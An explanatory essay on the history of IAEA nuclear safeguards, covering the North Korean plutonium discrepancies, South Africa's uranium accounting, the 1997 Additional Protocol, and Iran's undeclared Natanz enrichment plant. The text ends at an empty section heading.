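North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. It took until April 10, 1992, nearly five years too long, as Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, points out. Meanwhile it had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, since 1986. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calculates that a reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At 25 megawatts, running 80% of the time, that comes to

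25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.9 g ≈ 6.6 kg a year

This is an upper limit, because the reactor ran badly in its early years.

North Korea's first report, on May 4, 1992, listed the reactor, two much larger ones under construction and a nearly complete "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was a reprocessing plant 180 meters long and six stories high. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in March 1990, to process some damaged fuel rods from the reactor. According to Albright, the rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which about 90 grams came out as product and the rest stayed in the waste and equipment. Ninety grams is about 1% of a significant quantity.

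### How to date a separation

At first North Korea cooperated well. It let inspectors sample the plutonium and the waste. Its technicians had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and some reportedly received excessive doses of radiation as a result. Inspectors also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) where workers had handled the freshly purified plutonium.

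Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. The americium decays so slowly that one can ignore its losses over a few years. The dating works like this:

1. While spent fuel sits in storage, americium builds up in it.
2. When chemists separate the plutonium, they remove the americium, which sets the clock to zero.
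3. New americium then builds up in the purified plutonium at a known rate.
4. A laboratory counts the atoms of americium-241 and of the remaining plutonium-241. If R is the first number divided by the second, the age in years is

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year has passed since separation, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. Plutonium separated in March 1990 should have had a ratio of roughly 0.12 when laboratories analyzed it in the summer of 1992. The swipes pointed instead to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

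The method can give the wrong age. If chemists leave some americium behind, the plutonium looks older than it is, and a swipe that picks up dust from two operations gives an age between the two. But leftover americium can't make plutonium look younger, so the 1991 date is hard to dismiss as an error. Fedchenko explains in *Nuclear forensic analysis* that the "age" is the time since the last chemical purification, so purifying the same plutonium again in 1991 would also have produced that date. North Korea, however, said it had run the plant only once.

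Because the method depends on a ratio, it works with only a few specks of dust, but it cannot show whether they came from a gram of plutonium or several kilograms.

### Two gloves that did not match

The waste provided a separate check. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 shows how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated the fuel. Chemical separation does not change this share, because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Separation also always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If the product and the waste come from the same fuel, their plutonium must have the same isotopic composition.

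In North Korea's samples, the plutonium did not match the waste. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA 1993). The mismatch implied that there was both plutonium and waste that inspectors had not seen. The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which again suggested more plutonium.

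North Korea answered that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation across the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its case.

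The samples left two main possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel than it admitted from an older, Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would add at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. Or it might have removed a large amount of fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which was shut down for about 70 to 100 days in 1989. Albright estimates that operators could have removed half to all of the core in that time, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. At about 0.285 kg of plutonium per tonne, that fuel would have held 7 to 14 kg. After processing losses, North Korea might have had 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. Albright warns that such estimates may be high because analysts did not want to guess too low.

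### The demand for a special inspection

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but the waste is much harder to hide. Blix put it at about 200 cubic meters per kilogram of plutonium, so 10 kg would leave about 2,000 cubic meters. This is why two places at Yongbyon interested the IAEA so much.

The first site was a building about 150 meters from the reprocessing plant. Two IAEA officials visited it in September 1992 and saw a one-story building with military equipment inside. That fall, the United States supplied satellite pictures taken during its construction. They showed a lower story that North Korea had since buried, and trenches running toward the reprocessing plant, as if for pipes. The second site had the layout of an outdoor store for nuclear waste, much like one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later pictures showed it under a layer of earth, with trees and shrubs planted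 on top and the access road gone.

In May, North Korea had told the IAEA that agency officials could visit any site, declared or not. Blix tried for months to use this invitation, because an informal visit would be less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a hostile country. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts first, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This reply seems good on the evidence, though North Korea had a point that the pictures came from a government with its own interests.

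The IAEA formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. Later that month, staff presented the discrepancies and the satellite pictures to the Board of Governors in closed session. On February 25 the Board decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. On March 12 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty. On April 1, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and sent the case to the Security Council.

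The Council only invited North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it. Inspectors still did not get into the two sites. Kelley thinks the IAEA has in practice lost its right to special inspections by hardly ever using it, and that the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

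### The fuel rods of 1994

Inspectors could also settle the amount by examining the reactor's fuel. If the rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, they would show eight years of irradiation, but only five if operators had replaced them in 1989. The center of a core receives several times more irradiation than the edge, so inspectors needed a few hundred rods from known positions among the roughly 7,700 in the core.

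In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had asked for. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not choose any rods. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the chance to secure the right rods would disappear "within days". North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead, but the IAEA turned them down because nobody could tell where in the core a rod had been once it was in the pond. On June 2 the agency declared that it was too late to secure the right rods.

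In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste sites. Fischer describes the deal as an American decision to accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already separated in order to stop it from separating more.

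That choice is understandable given the quantities involved. The disputed plutonium came to perhaps 6 to 13 kg, while the fuel just unloaded held about 25 kg by Albright's estimate, and the larger reactor at Yongbyon could eventually have produced 40 to 50 kg a year. But the agreement collapsed before inspectors had entered either site, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. The IAEA had discovered within months that the declaration was false, but it never learned whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

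### South Africa opens its books

At almost the same time, inspectors had to establish a first inventory in South Africa, which had far more material than North Korea but whose government wanted them to succeed. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and its first report, that October, included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This material had been outside safeguards for most of its history, since a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, had made it between 1978 and 1989. Inspectors could measure the material in the vault, but they also had to find out whether the plant had made more.

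They approached this in two ways. One was a balance of uranium-235 over the plant's whole life:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over

The other was to estimate what the plant could have produced, using its electricity consumption, the hours each section ran and the daily operating logs. To hide some of the product, South Africa would have had to falsify all these records consistently.

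Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many of its records since the mid-1970s. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA officials recall reconstructing 15 years of operation with hand calculators. They took samples of the documents to forensic laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, and the laboratories all got the same result when they dated the ink and paper. One of the officials had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognize the habits of the people who had filled them in.

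Even so, the uranium-235 did not balance at first. The likely cause, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), was the depleted uranium. The plant's managers thought it was worth little and had no formal program for checking its measurements. But there was a great deal of it, and for every 100 tonnes, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the enrichment shifts the balance by 10 kg of uranium-235, or two-fifths of a significant quantity.

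The team returned four more times and examined many thousands of records. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work greatly reduced the discrepancy, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared uranium matched what the plant had received and could have made. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy before or after this work. For a stock containing 500 kg of uranium-235, a 5% error would equal one significant quantity, so a match within normal uncertainty does not strictly rule out that a bomb's worth is missing. A second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, still had an unexplained discrepancy in 1993, and South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it gave to its weapons program.

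South Africa's openness also had limits. In its first report, it did not mention that the enriched uranium had come from six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh, all dismantled before safeguards began. The country had no legal duty to reveal this. In 1992 inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, saw a metal shed that their hosts described as a store and workshop, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. Their report was correct, because South Africa had never tested a bomb, but the country had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program in March 1993, and that July inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete.

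The IAEA accepted the remaining uncertainty mainly because South Africa gave its inspectors broad access. South Africa promised in writing that they could go anywhere at any time, and it kept the promise when they named places themselves. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says in the PNNL discussion that the more transparency a state offers, the more inspectors can accept certain gaps. This carries some risk, since a government could be open about nearly everything to protect one secret. But a hidden stock would have had to stay undetected through repeated visits, interviews with the people who ran the plants, and checks against records that South Africa could not easily have forged. It also helped that the government had already given up its weapons and had little reason to keep back a few kilograms.

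Verifying South Africa's nuclear material took much longer than the political decision to trust the country. The IAEA first concluded that all of the material was in peaceful use in its report for 2010. Minty, South Africa's governor on the IAEA Board, said this took nearly 18 years. In 2012, inspectors were still working out what some of the enriched uranium waste contained. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections, regards the waste as an accounting problem, not a sign that the program might return.

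## The Additional Protocol of 1997

South Africa's government let inspectors go wherever they asked, which is a large part of why the IAEA came to trust its declaration. No safeguards agreement required that, and few governments would offer it. Iraq's secret program prompted reform, and from 1991 the IAEA and its member states argued over how much of this access they could turn into a standing obligation. The result was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board of Governors approved in May 1997. The IAEA gained practice with many of its methods in North Korea and South Africa during the talks.

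### What the IAEA could do without new powers

In November 1991, the IAEA's staff sent the Board their first proposals, which dealt only with rights the agency already had. On February 25, 1992, the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at American government laboratories, describes this wording as ambiguous. The Board may have meant that it expected few violations, or that special inspections should be a last resort even when there was something to investigate.

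The staff had also proposed using information that governments collect "through national means", which meant intelligence. Some members strongly supported this and others opposed it, and the Board left it out of its decision. Germany and Belgium objected immediately. The German representative argued that the director general had the authority, and even the duty, to use all the information he had, whatever its source. A year later the Board looked at American satellite pictures of Yongbyon, which in practice more or less settled whether the agency could use intelligence.

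Another change in 1992 set an earlier deadline for reporting new plants. Until then, a state had to send design information no later than 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a plant. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, a state could finish building a plant without telling anyone and still comply. Under the new rule, a state would send the information as soon as it decided to build, but each state had to accept the change for itself. In 1993 the Board added a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment.

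### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA gave the rest of the work to a small team with a manager, six task officers, and staff from the legal and external relations divisions. The effort was called Programme 93+2 because the team had two years to report, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team worked out the technical, legal and financial consequences of each idea and ran field trials.

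It then sorted the measures by legal authority. Part I held the measures the IAEA could take under existing safeguards agreements, and Part II, which became the Additional Protocol, held those that needed new consent from states.

| Subject | Part I: existing authority | Part II: new consent |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Design information once a state decides to build | Plans for the next ten years |
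| Buildings | Agreed points in declared plants, plus special inspections | Every building on a declared site, and some places elsewhere |
| Swipe samples | Anywhere inspectors already had access | Other places the IAEA names |
| Early-stage uranium | Reports of imports and exports | Mines, ore mills and large stocks |
| Equipment | Voluntary reports on trade | Required reports on exports and on some manufacturing |

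In 1995 the Board accepted the IAEA's plan to take swipe samples wherever inspectors already had access. Inspectors could therefore look for traces of secret work inside declared plants, two years before the Protocol existed.

### The bargain over Part II

The IAEA's staff submitted a draft protocol in June 1996. Committee 24, which was open to all member states, negotiated it from July 1996 to April 1997.

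Governments negotiating the protocol had different concerns. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries expected to bear most of the cost and intrusion. Developing countries feared that safeguards would reduce the IAEA's technical assistance to them. A few states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly wanted to be exempt from the new rules. Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, according to Oliver Meier, a researcher whom Rosenthal and colleagues quote. Rosenthal and colleagues also think the text could not have passed unless the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed to accept some of it. The United States accepted every measure, while China and Russia accepted only those that concern their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

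The compromise deprived the IAEA of a good deal of information. The United States had wanted states to report trade in dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but that proposal was dropped before the 1996 draft. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports and that inspectors verify them. The final text requires regular reports only on exports, with no systematic checking. Its lists also omit equipment for designing or building the bomb itself.

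### What a state must declare

Article 2 of the Protocol extends a state's reports beyond nuclear material and the plants that handle it to the activities around them. A state has 180 days to make its first declaration and must update most of it every year. The main items are:

- research on enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is involved
- a map of each nuclear site, with the use of every building on it
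- the location and capacity of uranium mines and ore mills
- stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for full safeguards, if they exceed 10 tonnes
- the manufacture of 15 kinds of equipment, including centrifuge rotors and electromagnetic separators like Iraq's
- exports of specialized nuclear equipment, every three months

The protocol includes research without nuclear material, which matters because a centrifuge program can run for years before it needs any uranium. Engineers first have to make rotors, spin them in a vacuum and find out why they break, and states did not report any of this work under the old practice.

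The 10-tonne threshold is fairly generous. If an enrichment plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, 10 tonnes of natural uranium yields about 46 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which is more than one and a half significant quantities. The threshold spares states a lot of paperwork, but an amount below it could still be enough for a first bomb.

### Where inspectors may go

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. Articles 4 and 5 set different conditions for different places.

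| Place | Reason needed | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | None beyond a spot check for undeclared work | No exception |
| Mines, ore mills and declared stocks of impure uranium | None beyond a spot check for undeclared work | No exception |
| Declared workshops and laboratories elsewhere | A question or inconsistency | It must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
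| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency | It must try to offer nearby places or other means |

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before a visit. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. That right would have been useful at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

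The conditions are stricter outside declared sites. At a place the state has never mentioned, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, and may look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the question. Before requesting access over an inconsistency, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. It must put the request and its reasons in writing, and visits take place during working hours. The IAEA also may not verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a phrase meant to reassure governments that inspectors would not visit every workshop on a schedule.

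Baute said in the PNNL discussion that he worried when newspapers described this as access "anytime, anywhere", because the phrase could mislead readers about the IAEA's limits.

Article 7 allows managed access, which means a state may cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route through a building to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help others build weapons. These arrangements must still let inspectors do what they need to rule out undeclared work. Even the United States, which had pushed hardest for the Protocol, wanted such protection. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the papers sent to the Senate included an arrangement listing some of the measures the country planned to use.

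A day's warning gives a state enough time to remove documents or a small experiment, but far too little to strip out an enrichment plant and clean every surface. Inspectors can detect such a plant from a few particles left behind.

### What a cotton cloth can find

Environmental sampling works because handling nuclear material leaves dust behind. An inspector wipes a floor, a ventilation duct or a door frame with a clean cotton cloth and seals it in a bag. A laboratory then looks for individual particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes in a mass spectrometer.

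A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of these are uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with more than 11 billion in weapon-grade uranium. One particle can therefore reveal that someone enriched uranium. It cannot show how much uranium they enriched, or where, because it may have arrived on secondhand equipment or someone's shoes. Individual particles are also hard to date, and laboratories were still developing ways to do so in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

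Inspectors need a specific location before they can take swipe samples, so negotiators also wanted a method for searching whole regions. Article 9 provides for wide-area sampling, in which stations collect samples of air, water or soil over a large area. Inspectors may not use this method until the Board approves it, and the Board has never done so.

One reason is the method's short range. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) estimates that this method could detect a small enrichment operation from at most about 30 kilometers away, depending on the weather. A station with that range covers about 2,800 square kilometers. Iran's area is about 1.65 million square kilometers, so covering it would take more than 580 stations, since their circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

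### How a longer declaration exposes a hidden plant

A secret plant needs uranium, equipment, trained people and electricity, and the Protocol makes a state account for more of these. Inspectors can compare every extra item in a declaration with other evidence.

Suppose a state's mines can produce 100 tonnes of uranium a year, and the plant that processes it reports receiving 80. The other 20 tonnes could yield about 92 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, more than three significant quantities. The difference may be innocent, since mines often run below capacity. The Protocol does not require detailed accounting at mines, but the IAEA can ask for the actual production figure, compare it with satellite images of the mine, and visit. A state hiding the missing uranium would therefore have to keep its paperwork consistent with activity at both the mine and the processing plant.

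If a supplier reports exporting centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no centrifuge work, the supplier's report or the country's declaration is wrong or incomplete. Scientific papers can also contradict a declaration, for instance when a physicist publishes results from a laboratory that the government left off its list.

The Protocol also gives the IAEA a less confrontational way to follow up a tip than a special inspection. As a hypothetical example, if inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a warehouse once held centrifuges, and swipe samples would find traces in 80% of such cases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. A few such visits can make a false tip much less credible, while a positive sample or an unexplained refusal gives the IAEA solid grounds for going to the Board.

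### South Korea's small experiments

South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. While preparing their first declaration that summer, officials learned that scientists at the state's atomic energy institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000. The government reported the experiments to the IAEA in August.

According to the IAEA's report to its Board that November, the scientists had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10%, although some of it reached 77%. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. South Korea also acknowledged that researchers had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, and inspectors learned of undeclared uranium metal, some of which had been used in the laser experiments. The Board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the Security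 Council, since the quantities were small and nothing suggested that the work was continuing.

South Korea should have reported all this nuclear material under its original safeguards agreement. The Protocol gave the government a new reason to ask its laboratories what they had been doing, since they could soon expect visits from inspectors. The IAEA had asked to see the laser laboratories before the Protocol took effect, and South Korea had declined.

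The South Korean case is good evidence that the Protocol can lead a country that intends to cooperate to disclose forgotten or embarrassing work. It is weaker evidence about a government that is hiding a program, since South Korea could perhaps have kept quiet about a dismantled experiment of this size without being caught.

### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the best result is the "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA draws it only if inspectors find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hidden anything elsewhere. The agency must first study the whole country, which often takes years.

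Under the current method, described in the IAEA's 2025 report, analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting spent fuel to a secret reprocessing plant. They estimate how long each route would take, using a model of an undeclared plant with standard processing times. Routes of two years or less count as near term, and those of five years or more as long term. Analysts give the most attention to short routes and those that use the most sensitive material. They then choose measures to detect individual steps. For undeclared steps, these are mainly complementary access and the study at headquarters of satellite images, trade data, publications and other information.

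States also benefit from the broader conclusion, because it allows the IAEA to inspect them less. If the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can take up to a year, instead of three months, to detect missing spent fuel. This saving mattered because, according to the Washington Institute, the IAEA's budget had not grown in the 15 years to 2002. But if the IAEA wrongly concluded that a state had no hidden plants, its checks on that state's declared material would also be weaker.

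The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, for 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had a protocol in force. Being under evaluation does not mean a state is accused of wrongdoing. Ukraine, for instance, again missed the broader conclusion because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material, but the IAEA found no sign of weapons work in the country.

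The broader conclusion means that the IAEA looked in many places, with the tools it had, and found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It does not certify that the country has none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the IAEA was to find a hidden plant if one existed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Who tells the inspectors where to look

The IAEA buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific journals and company records, and uses software to sort through this material, but it has no spies or satellites of its own. According to Baker, the search for secret sites depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, alongside the IAEA's own more limited information.

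That dependence causes trouble when governments withhold what they know. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. The United States didn't brief the IAEA on it until April 2008. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits, and without a protocol in force the IAEA had no easy way to require them.

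Tips can also be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents it had received from the United States about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its analysts had detected the forgeries mostly by checking names, dates and letterheads. A government hostile to the country it accuses has reasons to exaggerate, and the IAEA needs its own evidence before other states will believe the charge.

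Better access does not remove this dependence. Every country is too large to search at random, and under the Protocol inspectors need somebody to supply a specific question before they can visit an unknown building.

### How well safeguards have worked

Safeguards have a very good record on declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of nuclear material under a Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement, up to the time they wrote. North Korea did turn monitored spent fuel into plutonium for weapons in 2003, but only after it had expelled the inspectors, so the diversion was not secret.

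Inspectors have a much worse record on undeclared plants. They missed Iraq's program for a decade. Libya secretly bought centrifuges while under comprehensive safeguards. It gave them up in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States, which had tracked its suppliers. Syria built its reactor without telling the IAEA. Baker concludes that the system built around declared plants repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, though in each case the weapons program ended or came to light before it produced a bomb.

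Baker finds no known major failure where states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, and that count leaves out any violation that went undetected. The sample is also skewed, because governments that plan to cheat have good reason to stay out of the Protocol. Neither Libya nor Syria had one in force at the time. Iran, the most serious test so far, signed in 2003 but applied the Protocol only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 (IAEA, 2023; Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

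The Additional Protocol has barely been tested against a determined violator that remained under it. It very probably makes a hidden program slower and more expensive, because the state has to keep more false accounts consistent. Whether it would catch a competently hidden program is still a guess.

The latest setback concerns declared material, which safeguards used to handle best. The European Union notes that for 2025 the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several plants, including highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can no longer rule out a diversion, though this doesn't establish that one occurred.

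### Who has stayed out

By mid-2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, bringing the total to 140. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have Additional Protocols, each fitted to their special status.

These totals make the system look slightly stronger than it is. In 2025, 99 states had so little nuclear material that simplified agreements suspended most of the usual inspection procedures. Another protocol in a country with no reactor is welcome but changes little, and the protocol's absence from a handful of other countries matters more.

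In 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Only Mexico has since brought a protocol into force.

Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It wants to protect its centrifuge designs, and it argues that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Managed access protects the designs reasonably well, but no inspection procedure can resolve the complaint about fairness. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency set up in 1991, and Argentina has been reluctant to adopt the protocol without Brazil. Their joint inspections concentrate on declared material, however, so they leave the same gap as the original IAEA agreements in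 detecting undeclared facilities.

Egypt objects to accepting stricter inspections while Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, remains outside the treaty and avoids comprehensive inspections. This objection, too, has little to do with how the Protocol works.

Saudi Arabia is now the most pressing case. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States that would let it build reactors and enrich uranium without signing the Protocol. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in September that an arrangement close to the Protocol on some points was being prepared. In November he called the planned inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). American lawmakers had not yet approved the deal.

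The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such visits could well catch a declared enrichment plant making something it should not, but inspectors would have no right to visit a second plant that Saudi Arabia had not declared.

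## Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1974, and inspectors visited its declared facilities from then on. Yet Iran twice got far into building an enrichment plant before telling the IAEA, first at Natanz and then at Fordow. When Natanz was revealed in 2002, Iran had not signed the Additional Protocol, which was then five years old.

### The announcement of August 2002

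On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group opposed to the Iranian government, announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites. One, at Arak, would make heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water. The other was near Natanz, about 100 miles north of Isfahan. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh 2002), the group's American representative said that Iran's atomic energy organization was disguising Natanz as a project to hold back the desert and running it through a front company called Kala-Electric. He said the local governor's office could not find out what was happening at the site, and a dispute followed.

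Jafarzadeh did not mention enrichment. The next day, Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, with a research laboratory. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to find the two sites on commercial satellite images. In December, one of its analysts was the first to say publicly that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant.

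People still argue about where the exile group got its information. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues that it was secondhand. He relies mainly on Mark Hibbs, a trade journalist, who reported in December 2002 that American agencies had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. According to Hibbs, the United States had given the IAEA the site's coordinates about six months earlier, and the IAEA had assigned a few people to study satellite images. Lewis (2007) dates that briefing to only a few weeks before the press conference. He thinks someone leaked the same intelligence to the exiles, who then got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence.

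There is good evidence that the United States knew first. Hibbs's sources were anonymous, but Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, confirmed the timing of the briefing. The evidence for a leak is much weaker. The group credited its own people inside Iran, and some of the details it announced, such as the quarrel with the governor's office and the street address of the front company, seem more likely to have come from an informant than from a satellite analyst. The group may have had both kinds of source.

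The announcement mattered even if the IAEA already had the coordinates. In September ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, to confirm what the press had reported, which was probably easier than confronting him with another government's intelligence. Aghazadeh agreed to a visit in October, but it did not take place until February 21 and 22, 2003.

### Why the unfinished plant was legal

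The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), ElBaradei's report to the Board that June, describes two plants that Iran showed him at Natanz. A pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges was nearly complete, with more than 100 casings in place. Next to it, Iran was building a commercial plant for over 50,000.

Building them in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. The agreement requires design information on a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" and leaves the exact deadline to a technical annex, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran's annex dated from 1976, and its Code 3.1 still contained the old 180-day deadline because Iran had not accepted the Board's 1992 change.

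Iran declared the commercial plant well within the old limit. The plant started up in February 2007, so Iran could have kept it secret until August 2006. At the pilot plant, Iran fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge on June 25, 2003. The old rule's deadline, 180 days earlier, was December 27, 2002, two months before ElBaradei's visit. To comply, Iran would have had to declare the pilot plant earlier or start it later. The IAEA did not include this among the failures it listed in June, perhaps because the plant was still empty when Iran declared it.

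During the visit Iran agreed to the newer rule, which required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one, and it confirmed this in a letter on February 26. It had not yet agreed to the Protocol, which was separate from this rule.

### The uranium that arrived in 1991

The first breach the IAEA could prove was Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported twelve years earlier, in 1991. The shipment contained 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (an intermediate compound) and 400 kg of uranium dioxide. An American official told the Arms Control Association that China was the supplier. The IAEA had asked the supplier about the shipment repeatedly, but the supplier confirmed it only shortly before the February visit. Iran then admitted the import.

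Iran said the shipment was too small to need reporting. Its safeguards agreement sets a threshold of one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment and equals 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The shipment contained about 1.3 tonnes, which is below that threshold, but the threshold applies only to an extra duty to give notice before a large import arrives. The duty to report the material itself has no such minimum. Enriched to 90%, the whole shipment would have yielded about 6 kg, less than a quarter of a significant quantity.

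Once Iran had declared the uranium, inspectors could apply ordinary material accountancy to it. In March 2003 they checked the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and found 1.9 kg missing. Iran blamed leaking valves and a storage area that reached 55°C in summer, but the IAEA's specialists did not believe the explanation. A shortfall of 0.2% would be within the measurement error at a working enrichment plant, but it was easy to detect in a small closed cylinder.

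Inspectors also sampled the waste from Iran's experiments with the imported tetrafluoride. In July the laboratory found depleted uranium in the waste, although Iran had declared no depleted tetrafluoride. Iran then admitted to more experiments, which had used uranium it had reported to the IAEA as lost in processing. That category covers material that spills or sticks to equipment.

According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran had written off 13.1 kg of depleted uranium dioxide in this way. About half had gone into targets for the Tehran research reactor, and chemists had extracted a small amount of plutonium from some of these targets between 1988 and 1992. The IAEA had exempted this uranium from safeguards in 1978 at Iran's request, much as it had exempted the fuel element from which Iraq separated its first plutonium.

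### The workshop with no keys

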